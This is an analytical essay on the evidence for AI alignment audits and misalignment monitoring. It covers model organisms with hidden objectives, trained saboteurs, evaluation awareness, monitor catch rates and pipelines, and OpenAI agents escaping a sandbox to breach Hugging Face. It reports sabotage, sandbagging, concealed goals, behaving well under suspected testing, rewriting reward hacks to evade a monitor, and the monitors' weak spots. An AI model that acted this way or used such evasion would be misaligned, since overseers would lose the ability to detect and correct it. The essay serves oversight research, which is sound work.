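Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, answered that the second survey's estimate of supplement use was implausible. It implied that only 8.6% of athletes at Doha had taken dietary supplements in the past year, whereas other studies of elite athletes suggest about 70%, and the first survey gave 70.1%. Petróczi and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that the question covered only herbal, mineral and vitamin supplements. But they also reported that about 37% of 653 doping-control records listed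 supplements taken in the few days before a test, which makes 8.6% for a whole year very hard to believe.

The second survey also required athletes to keep count in their heads. Ulrich and colleagues showed that if the athletes forgot some of the true statements, the same answers would be consistent with at least 36.7% doping at Daegu and 39.9% at Doha. Their model fits the Doha answers better than Petróczi's does but the Daegu answers worse, so fit alone doesn't show which model is right.

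Blood samples, which don't depend on what athletes say, suggest that 18% of the endurance athletes at Daegu had doped their blood, according to Petróczi and colleagues. This is close to their own estimate of 21.2%, but the 18% leaves out every other kind of doping. I find the first survey's figures more believable than the second's, mainly because of the supplement question, but anything from a fifth to a half of the athletes at Daegu seems possible.

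The researchers also needed approval from the IAAF, the sport's governing body, to publish these figures, and the first survey came out six years after the events. Ulrich accused the IAAF of blocking publication, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*. The IAAF denied this and said it had "serious reservations" about how the researchers had interpreted the results.

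### From athletes to AI models

The same survey wouldn't work on copies of an AI model. An athlete can safely admit to doping because the survey only produces an estimate for the group, and nobody in the group is punished for it. If a developer surveyed 1,000 copies of a schemer and concluded that many of them had harmful aims, it would withdraw all 1,000, so each copy would have as much reason to lie as if the developer had asked it directly. A model with context-dependent misalignment might have no reason to lie, but it might be unable to predict how it would behave in a situation it has never encountered.

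People who beat a test sometimes confess years later, or investigators find other evidence against them. Researchers can then count these cases as ones the test missed. A model might confess too, but the developer would need a way to check whether the confession was true.

Anti-doping authorities also test thousands of athletes who use different drugs at different times. If each doper had a 1% chance of being caught, testing 200 of them would give an 87% chance of at least one positive. With 200 copies of one model, the chance of catching any might stay close to 1%, because the same blind spot in the monitoring may hide them all. But a developer who catches one copy learns something about the rest, whereas authorities usually learn little about other athletes from one positive test.

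Developers can also test models in ways that would be impossible with people. They can run the same test on a model thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one detail at a time, and read much of what it writes while deciding what to do. A polygraph examiner has only one employee to test, who is nervous and remembers the last test. A model may therefore be easier to study than a spy, but we can't estimate how much easier from the medical, polygraph or doping figures.

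## What have audits of deliberately misaligned models shown?

AI developers can test their audits by building model organisms, which are models deliberately made to be misaligned, and asking auditors to find out what is wrong with them. Anthropic has run several such tests, and its auditors found the problem in most of the models. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a developer wants to conclude from an audit that finds nothing.

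### How high a catch rate does an audit need?

In Redwood Research's example from earlier, a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and the tests block 95% of schemers and 10% of other models. A model that passes has a 1.4% chance of being a schemer. Before running the tests, the developer has a 1% chance of deploying a schemer (20% × 5%). The 1.4% is slightly higher because it covers only the 73% of models that pass.

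The strength of a clean result depends on how much more likely it is for a non-schemer than for a schemer. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − catch rate)

The ratio here is 90% ÷ 5%, or 18, which Redwood rounds to 20. A 20% chance of scheming means odds of 4 to 1 against it. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 72 to 1 against, or a 1 in 73 chance of scheming.

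The next table shows the same calculation for other catch rates and for a developer who starts with a 2% estimate that the model is scheming. The false alarm rate is always 10%.

| Catch rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of scheming after a clean audit, starting from 20% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 12% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 18 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

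A method that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of only 9. Raising its catch rate to 95% doubles the ratio because it halves the number of schemers that pass. Reducing false alarms helps much less. Even with no false alarms, a ratio of 20 requires a catch rate of 95%.

Redwood's 90% refers to confidence in the method itself, so repeating the tests may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a schemer could recognise every scenario the auditors can build. Even if the audit would otherwise catch every schemer, the ratio can't exceed 10, no matter how many scenarios they try.

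Redwood also expects many results to be ambiguous. Ordinary models make strange mistakes, so a security hole in a model's code could be an accident. Automated searches for bad behaviour will probably find some in any model if they run long enough. Someone then has to decide whether the findings amount to scheming, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to decide that they don't. The developer could also train the model on the worst examples and run the tests again. So Redwood thinks such tests are much better at showing that a model is scheming than at showing that it isn't. This argument only covers tests of behaviour, though, and some audits also examine a model's training data or internal workings.

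### A model with a secret objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated the same version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. Researchers invented 52 errors, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught Haiku that reward models make them. They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. At first it readily admitted this, so the researchers trained it not to.

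The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that identifies concepts active inside a model, to find the training documents that described the errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data worked just as well for this. The autoencoder was more useful when the search started from a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text turned up only more recipes, while the autoencoder showed that the model was also representing the reward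 models' errors.

As Anthropic itself notes, the three successes may be weak evidence about accidental misalignment, because a developer might have no documents that describe what is wrong with its model. The fourth team's failure is most relevant to outside auditors, who often have less access than a developer's own staff. Because all four teams studied the same model, we can't estimate from the game what share of misaligned models an audit would catch.

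### Planted quirks and reward hacking

Anthropic later automated much of this work. Its April 2026 report describes a test in which an auditing agent, without human help, identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours in versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers had planted these behaviours through written instructions rather than training. One of the three behaviours the agent missed was quietly putting too little effort into research, which is easy to confuse with a lack of ability. Anthropic also rates its monitoring as weak against this behaviour, so the audit and the monitoring may well miss the same models.

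Another exercise used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 from research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic trained them with realistic variants of its usual process, and they became subtly misaligned. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than similar models trained for comparison. In a brief manual review, researchers found that each model showed deception that would have triggered a major investigation if found in a real product.

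However, the reviewers also found less serious but still concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. This makes the false alarm rate hard to judge. The automated audit also had a matching model to compare with each model it audited, whereas a developer auditing a real model can compare it with earlier releases, which will differ in many other ways.

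### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an audit for false alarms as well as missed saboteurs. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent ran the same tests as in a real audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

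Bowman classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The 50% threshold was enough to win the game, but it is far above the 1.4% in Redwood's example. The benign models raised some red flags that he would have followed up in a real audit.

The automated agent would have found only one saboteur by itself. It had collected clear evidence against all three, and its scores for individual transcripts nearly always reflected this. But it left the evidence against two of them out of its summaries, and those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. A few incriminating transcripts made little difference to an average over thousands, many of which showed milder odd behaviour. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

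This was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well as those models, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. But Treutlein and colleagues say a more important limitation is that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their aims or recognise tests.

One transcript suggests how much this could matter. A saboteur was given an unauthorised order to release another model. It wrote that the situation might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. An auditor would want to see that refusal, and only the written reasoning, which mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, revealed that the model was misaligned.

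### The model that the audit missed

Anthropic's most recent exercise, also described in the April report, involved a model that put bugs and other flaws into code, but only after someone had used it several times with the same external memory file. Anthropic had not trained the model to hide this behaviour or to avoid mentioning it elsewhere, but the audit still missed it.

Monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and Anthropic's tools for checking training flagged the data that had produced it. Anthropic also points out that its staff don't currently use models in the way that triggers the sabotage, so a real model with this flaw would do no harm until their habits changed. That is a fair reason to think the miss was less serious than it sounds. But habits do change, especially when developers introduce new tools, and then only the monitoring would protect the code from the model. The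 exercise is good evidence for using both safeguards, provided that the monitor also works on models that try to evade it.

Anthropic wrote that auditing had detected misaligned models in all its earlier exercises. This is true only if an exercise counts as a success when some auditors found some of the models. One of the four teams failed in the first game, and the automated agent missed 3 of 10 planted behaviours. The first game was also the only major exercise in which Anthropic worked extensively to make the misaligned trait hard to discover.

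### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* covers many more models than Anthropic's own exercises. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to teach each model not to confess.

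A language-model agent investigates each model with various tools and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

| Models | Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Best single tool added | 58.0% |
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confession | Average over all tool sets | 51.3% |
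| Trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | Average over all tool sets | 22.2% |

The last two rows cover the same 14 behaviours and the same agent, so the gap comes from how the researchers built the models. The best tool, which had the target model continue text outside the usual chat format, raised success above 80% on models trained on documents. But on the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had tested these tools only on the easier models would be far too confident in them. *AuditBench* recommends testing on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind a future misaligned model will resemble.

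Some results are encouraging because they suggest that auditors may not always have to guess what triggers context-dependent misalignment. In one test, the target models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to pretend to work for Anthropic. When it used a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users who mentioned Anthropic. The agent then knew what to try, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

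The success rates could overstate or understate what a real audit would achieve. Ten guesses are generous, and every target had something to find, so the rates don't measure false alarms, which could be common with some tools. One tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often claimed to be misaligned in ways they weren't, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

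On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a real auditor could combine the results of many runs. In one of the audited models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation through ordinary conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. An auditor could check all 160 guesses from those 16 runs, since confirming a guess is easier than thinking of it. The agent also had to name the behaviour, whereas a developer might hold a model back after seeing only that something was wrong.

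### What three successes can show

An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs like the ones Treutlein and colleagues trained would catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³). Any lower catch rate would make that result less than 5% likely, so 37% is the 95% lower confidence bound on the rate.

| Exercise | Found | Lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 37% |
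| Reward-hacking models | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Behaviours planted by instructions | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| All nine models that Anthropic trained for these exercises | 8 of 9 | 57% |
| A perfect score on *AuditBench* (hypothetical) | 56 of 56 | 94.8% |

The fourth row counts the model from the first game as found, because three teams found it, and the model with the memory file as missed. Combining such different models is questionable, but even the combined bound is far below 95%.

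To show a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, auditors would need to catch 59 misaligned models out of 59. If they missed one, they would need to catch 92 out of 93. Even catching all 56 *AuditBench* models would fall just short. Those models also cover only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated models would.

There is even less evidence on false alarms. Clearing both benign models tested is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

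A developer may not need this much certainty, though. To work out the chance that a model that passes is a schemer, the developer needs its best estimate of the catch rate, not a lower bound. Suppose it began by treating every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Laplace's rule then gives the expected rate as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of tests plus two. Three successes in three tests give 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. With no false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and a clean audit would reduce a 20% chance of scheming to 4.8%. The expected rate would reach 95% after 18 successes in a row, so requiring 59 is a demanding standard.

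All of these calculations assume that a real misaligned model would be no harder to catch than the test models. Suppose a developer has shown that its audit catches 95% of test models, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it would catch only 20% of real misaligned models. Its expected catch rate for a real one is then 80% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%). With 10% false alarms, an aligned model would be 4.5 times as likely as a misaligned one to pass the audit, down from 18 times. Testing more models of the same kind wouldn't raise this ratio much, because it can't show whether real misaligned models are harder to catch.

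### Models that recognise tests

A real schemer might differ from the test models by noticing when it is being audited. Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing, but this doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. To find out whether it did, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity representing awareness of being tested and reran the tests.

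The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, the behaviours most relevant to scheming, changed little. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't behaving well merely because it suspected a test. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that was behaving well only for that reason, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic audits.

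Anthropic relies more on observing its own staff's early use of the model, because this work is real. The company calls these data inherently immune to the problem, which seems a little too strong. A scheming model could tell that the work was real and still wait to misbehave until it had more access. Early use also includes fewer of the extreme situations in which a model might misbehave, and Anthropic depends on the artificial tests for those.

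Developers can make these tests more realistic, but only up to a point. In most automated audits, the auditing agent has to invent the files and tools that the model sees. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the agent real ones. They showed a language model judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. This judge chose it 4.6% of the time when the agent had invented everything and 32.8% when the agent had real files and tools.

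The tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding problems that it could solve only by cheating. It didn't cheat significantly more or less often when the tests were more realistic. Kissane and colleagues caution that other models might react differently, or that a model might change its behaviour only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it.

They had much less success with a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown. Even with real materials, the judge almost never mistook the audit for real use. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19%. The situation itself revealed that it was a test. This is a serious problem for audits because the most harmful actions tend to occur in unusual, high-stakes situations.

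Kissane and colleagues found that the judge often mistook real conversations for tests if they involved harmful requests. A schemer with the same bias would suspect a test when it had a real opportunity to do harm, and might not take it. The pairwise comparison probably also makes tests look easier to recognise than they are, because a model under audit sees only one situation.

### Awareness in later models

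Several developers' documents suggest that the problem is growing. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being evaluated as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. OpenAI reported in the system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. The commentator Zvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects later versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction extrapolates from two models, but OpenAI is cautious too. It wrote in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the findings on awareness.

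Training may contribute to models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or supervise its work. Metagaming increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some alignment training at least doubled how often a model showed awareness of being tested. Training a model to behave better could therefore also make its good behaviour harder to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

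### When a model behaves better outside the test

The influence doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. In a post after the release of GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because people usually expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is watching.

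OpenAI thinks the explanation may be what a model believes the test is for. A model might try to get around a warning it sees as part of a puzzle, but take the same warning seriously when a real company's systems are at stake. If so, the tests overestimated how often these models would ignore a warning in deployment. OpenAI gave no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares this method with deliberately difficult test prompts, using 13 categories of behaviour whose frequency had changed a lot. The simulations correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 categories, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The method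 is useful for behaviour that is common enough to count, but much less useful for an attempt at serious harm that a model might make once in a million conversations. OpenAI also warns that models may still notice inconsistencies in the simulated tools.

OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests could still rank models even when they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave. This is reassuring about models that behave somewhat differently in tests than in ordinary use, but a scheming model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly in all of them would be ranked first.

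## What do tests of monitors show about real attempts?

A misaligned model that passes its audit still has to get past monitors once it is in use. Anthropic tested the same monitors on many kinds of case, according to its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The share they caught ranged from 100% to about 0%, depending on the kind of case.

### Two monitors and many catch rates

Both monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model they watch. The reasoning monitor reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. The context monitor also reads the material the model was responding to, such as instructions and the results of earlier steps.

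The reasoning monitor flagged all three saboteurs from the audit exercise described earlier. It caught 96% of the stealthy SHADE-Arena conversations, and 97% after Anthropic removed direct mentions of the secret task from the model's reasoning, so the monitor doesn't seem to depend on those mentions.

The same monitor flagged only 72% of synthetic samples, in which another model played a misaligned character doing high-stakes work. In some of the samples it missed, the character considered a misaligned action but decided against it. Anthropic would like to catch these too, but missing them causes no immediate harm. If the monitor had a 72% chance of flagging each misaligned response, and the results were independent, it would flag at least one of three such responses 98% of the time.

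Anthropic tested the context monitor more widely and compared two versions. The later version reasons in writing before it reaches a verdict.

| Test of the context monitor | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Successful secret tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench, an unpublished Anthropic test | 70% | 93% |
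| Transcripts that people made for an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Medium-effort human strategies that largely failed to get past it | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best human strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version has mostly higher catch rates, but it also flags more than three times as much ordinary traffic, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more of everything.

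The seven internal transcripts are probably the closest to real misbehaviour in deployment. The later version caught five of them, one fewer than the earlier version. Seven cases are too few to compare the versions, and five catches are consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 34% to 95%. Still, the two misses are a reason not to expect the 100% on synthetic transcripts to hold in real use. The seven transcripts provide little evidence about schemers, because Mythos Preview usually didn't try to hide this kind of behaviour.

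Even the way testers present cases can greatly change how many a monitor catches. The later version caught 87% of the hard cases in MonitorBench, a set of tests for monitors. When Anthropic presented those cases in two other ways, the monitor caught 63% and 32%. Anthropic considers the presentation with the 32% result to be less similar to how it actually uses the monitor.

### Why the rows have no useful average

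A developer could change the average substantially by choosing which tests to include. The later version's mean catch rate across the synthetic transcripts, model-written attacks, medium-effort strategies and best strategy is 67%. If Anthropic had added four more sets of synthetic transcripts and the monitor had caught them all, its mean would have been 84% without any improvement to the monitor.

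The rows also count different things. The 100% is a share of transcripts, while the 7.5 out of 10 is a count of strategies. A strategy that gets past the monitor counts as only one of the ten, but a model that finds such a strategy could use it in every attempt.

To estimate the harm prevented, we would have to weight each row's catch rate by the share of expected harm from attempts like those in that row. Nobody knows those weights, and they depend partly on how the model chooses to make its attempts. If the model had all the results in the table, it would choose the best human strategy, and the monitor would catch about 0% of its attempts. If it had no information about the monitor, its attempts might look much more like the synthetic transcripts.

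### What if the model finds the best strategy?

Let q be the chance that a misaligned model finds the best strategy and can carry it out. (In the earlier discussion of deterrence, q had a different meaning.) Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attempts that use any other strategy and none that use this one. Then

overall catch rate = (1 − q) × 95%

| q | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
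| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 48% |

To claim an overall rate of 90%, a developer would need q to be at most about 5%. If q were high, improving the monitor on other strategies wouldn't help much. For example, if q were 50%, raising the rate on those strategies from 95% to 99% would increase the overall rate only from 48% to 50%. Repeated attempts wouldn't help much either, because a model that had found the strategy could keep using it.

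As in the earlier audit example, the share of harm prevented may be lower than the catch rate. Suppose 10% of misaligned models would find the strategy, but those models account for half of the expected harm. The monitor would catch 86% of misaligned models but prevent at most 48% of the harm.

### Knowledge, feedback and secrecy

Anthropic argues that q is low for Mythos Preview because the model doesn't know about the monitors' weaknesses and gets no feedback that would let it improve an attack. Anthropic's best guess is that, most of the time, an attack by the model would not exploit these weaknesses. Taken literally, this only puts q below 0.5, although the rest of the report suggests that Anthropic thinks it is much lower.

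Anthropic has some evidence that feedback matters from a test of a different monitor, which looks for reward hacking during training. It detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for Anthropic to rate them as a severe issue. Anthropic then took transcripts that the monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect.

With one rewrite and no feedback, Mythos Preview reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers these repeated edits unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. But the experiment shows how much a monitor's detection rate can depend on what the attacker learns from failed attempts.

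A safeguard that blocks actions immediately gives the model more feedback than a monitor that reviews them afterwards, because an agent can detect that an action has failed and try something else. When actions are reviewed afterwards, the model has usually gone on to other actions by the time anyone responds. Mythos Preview has already got past earlier versions of Anthropic's blocking measures to carry out harmless actions. Blocking may well be worth this disadvantage because it can prevent irreversible harm.

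The evidence that the model lacks knowledge is weaker. Mythos Preview failed to name the known weaknesses when asked, and so did a version trained to refuse fewer requests. But a scheming model that knew them would have a good reason to hide this, and training it to refuse less often wouldn't necessarily make it more honest about its plans.

Anthropic calls this reliance on the model's ignorance "security by obscurity", and it removed details of the weaknesses from the public report so that future models wouldn't find them in search results or training data. This is sensible, but it makes the monitors' effectiveness depend on keeping the weaknesses secret. If an agent found a description of them in an internal document, q could rise sharply for every copy of the model that read it. The monitors' catch rates in tests would stay the same, so the developer might not notice.

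### Stronger and weaker testers

The result for the best human strategy may understate how much protection a monitor provides, because the tester had advantages that Mythos Preview would lack. The tester, a METR staff member, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and could try one attack after another against the monitor. A model that gets no feedback would have to succeed without this practice.

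The model-written attacks provide some evidence that a model can know something about a strategy and still fail to carry it out. The attackers received different amounts of detail about the best human strategy, and the context monitor caught 14 of the 15 attacks. If a misaligned model had a 50% chance of learning the strategy and a 20% chance of carrying it out after learning it, q would be only 0.1.

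However, the 14 out of 15 result may overstate how well the monitor works. If the one successful attack came from an attacker that had received the most detail, the monitor could be much less effective against well-informed models than the total suggests. A scheming model might also write poor attacks on purpose to make the monitor look better than it was, which human testers don't usually have a motive to do.

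Red-teaming overstates protection if the testers are less capable than the model or give up too soon. A later model might find strategies that one person would miss in three weeks. The METR exercise found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about, which is mildly encouraging but also means that the test results don't include the most serious weaknesses.

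The improvement from 5 to 7.5 strategies has a similar problem. The METR tester practised mostly against the earlier version of the context monitor, so someone who had spent three weeks on the later version might have beaten it more often. But the tester did not practise against either version to find the strategies that beat only the earlier one, so the improvement on those strategies is probably real.

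These biases can distort the result of the same exercise in opposite directions, so we can't correct for them by always raising or lowering it. A catch rate from red-teaming is much easier to interpret if the developer also reports what the testers knew, how long they had and whether they could see the monitor's verdicts.

### From an attempt to a response

Anthropic's context monitor can flag only what it reads. It reads a random 25% of exchanges in which the model takes an action through the most common agent software, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

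Coverage is higher than these percentages, because each exchange includes earlier steps from the same session. Suppose a model does something harmful and the session continues for nine more exchanges. If the sampling is independent and the harmful act is visible in all ten exchanges, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading it at the 25% rate (1 − 0.75^10) and a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. The context monitor also reads everything that the reasoning monitor flags, which raises these chances, but for less common software the reasoning monitor reads only 5% of responses that contain reasoning and signs of tool use.

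The second stage of filtering then discards most of the context monitor's flags. To test it, Anthropic planted the five transcripts from its internal red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. With so few transcripts, that result is consistent with a true rate as low as 34%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many harmful cases each change would remove. It didn't run a similar test on the reasoning monitor's flags or test the whole pipeline on transcripts designed to evade it.

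Researchers then review about 50 records of the model's work each week. They report strange behaviour on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a careful schemer's actions might look like such failures. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but it hasn't evaluated how well they work and accepts that they may miss subtler cases.

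The losses add up even if each step works fairly well. The figures in the next table are invented, and each percentage applies only to the attempts that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Success rate | Attempts remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the attempt | 90% | 90 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 86 |
| The second stage keeps the flag | 80% | 68 |
| A researcher recognises the problem | 90% | 62 |
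| Staff respond before serious harm | 80% | 49 |

The developer in this example could truthfully publish a catch rate of 95%, although its pipeline would stop only about half of the attempts. It could stop more by sending more flags to researchers, but they would then have less time for each one. Staff may also find harmful changes outside the pipeline, when they review code or check results. But if the model uses a strategy that the monitor never flags, the pipeline's later steps can't help.

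### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed that a safeguard can be missing for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

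Those filters are meant to stop people from misusing the model, so the gap doesn't show that monitoring for misalignment failed. But a monitor that someone forgot to turn on would also catch nothing, whatever its catch rate in tests. The problems thezvi lists from the same report include such a case, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and no monitoring.

A developer can account for a gap in monitoring that it knows about. If a monitor covers only 80% of relevant activity and catches 95% of the attempts there, it catches 76% of all attempts, provided attempts are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored activity. A developer that wrongly believed it had full coverage would put the rate at 95%. If the model could tell which activity was unmonitored and made its attempts there, the true rate could be close to zero.

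In April, Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline didn't cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. The company used a separate system for reinforcement learning and doubted that this system would reliably catch rare incidents. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a new monitoring classifier for them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

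### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026, when its agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full capabilities. The monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

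OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and in October it described the new system and its tests in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In one test, which replayed the recorded activity from July, the strengthened monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving that environment.

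This result is useful because a failure would have shown that OpenAI's monitors still couldn't handle a type of incident that had already happened. The 30 hours also suggest that staff would have had time to stop the agents, but a replay doesn't test whether they would have understood the alert and responded correctly.

The replay is much weaker evidence about new incidents, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it strengthened the monitors. Suppose the new monitors are equally likely to work well in general or to work well only on incidents like the one in July. Suppose also that they have a 99% chance of passing the replay in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. Passing then raises the probability that they work well in general from 50% to only 51%. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published.

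Recorded actions also can't change in response to the monitors. The July agents were trying to solve the evaluation, and a schemer that expected monitoring might have acted differently from the start. The replay therefore can't measure q for a model that is trying to avoid detection.

An incident in September is better evidence because the monitors had to detect it as it happened. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Suppose monitors that work well in general would have caught this incident 90% of the time, and monitors that work only on familiar kinds of incidents would have caught it 30% of the time. If we had put the probability that these monitors work well in general at 50%, the catch would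 raise it to 75%.

The true increase is probably smaller. The September incident resembled the July incident in the most important respect, since both were escapes to the internet, so monitors built with July in mind might have had a much better than 30% chance of catching it. OpenAI can also report only the incidents it knows about, so one catch is consistent with a monitor that catches nearly everything or with one that has missed several other incidents.

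OpenAI's system has a partial check for such misses. Its first layer uses activation probes, which look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to the next layer, where another model reviews it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). Because this sample is one-twentieth of the unflagged activity, finding three harmful cases in it would suggest that the probes had missed about 60, not counting any that the reviewer also missed.

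For internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer. The reviewer checks when an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough for the July incident, which had a 30-hour delay, but too slow for an irreversible act that took ten minutes.

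By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that the company monitored most internal and external uses of its most advanced models, including all internal uses with tools. Wider coverage would address the most obvious failure in July. But it doesn't show how well measurements from limited settings carry over to unfamiliar ones, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls a central research question.

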